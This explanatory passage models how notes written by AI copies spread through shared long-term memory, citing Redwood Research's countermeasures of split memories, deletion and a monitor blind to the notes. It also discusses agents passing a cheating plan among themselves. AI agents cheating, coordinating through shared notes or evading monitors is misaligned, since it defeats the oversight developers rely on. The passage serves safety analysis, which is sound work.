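The formula for fitness shows that the spread of notes depends on how many copies share a memory. If 50 later copies read each note and 4% of them write another, each note has two successors on average and the notes multiply. Dividing the copies among five separate memories would reduce the readers of each note to ten, and the average number of successors to 0.4, so the notes would die out. Redwood Research proposes separate memories, along with regular deletion and a monitoring model that can't read the shared notes. All of these measures have a drawback, since developers provide long-term memory to make a system more useful.

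Plans could also pass between agents while they work. Suppose 1,000 agents with the same task can exchange messages, and one of them proposes a way to cheat. If 600 end up cheating, we can't tell from that number alone how many copied the plan, because similar models with the same task might have thought of it independently. Estimating how many copied it would require comparing agents that had read about the plan with otherwise similar agents that had not.
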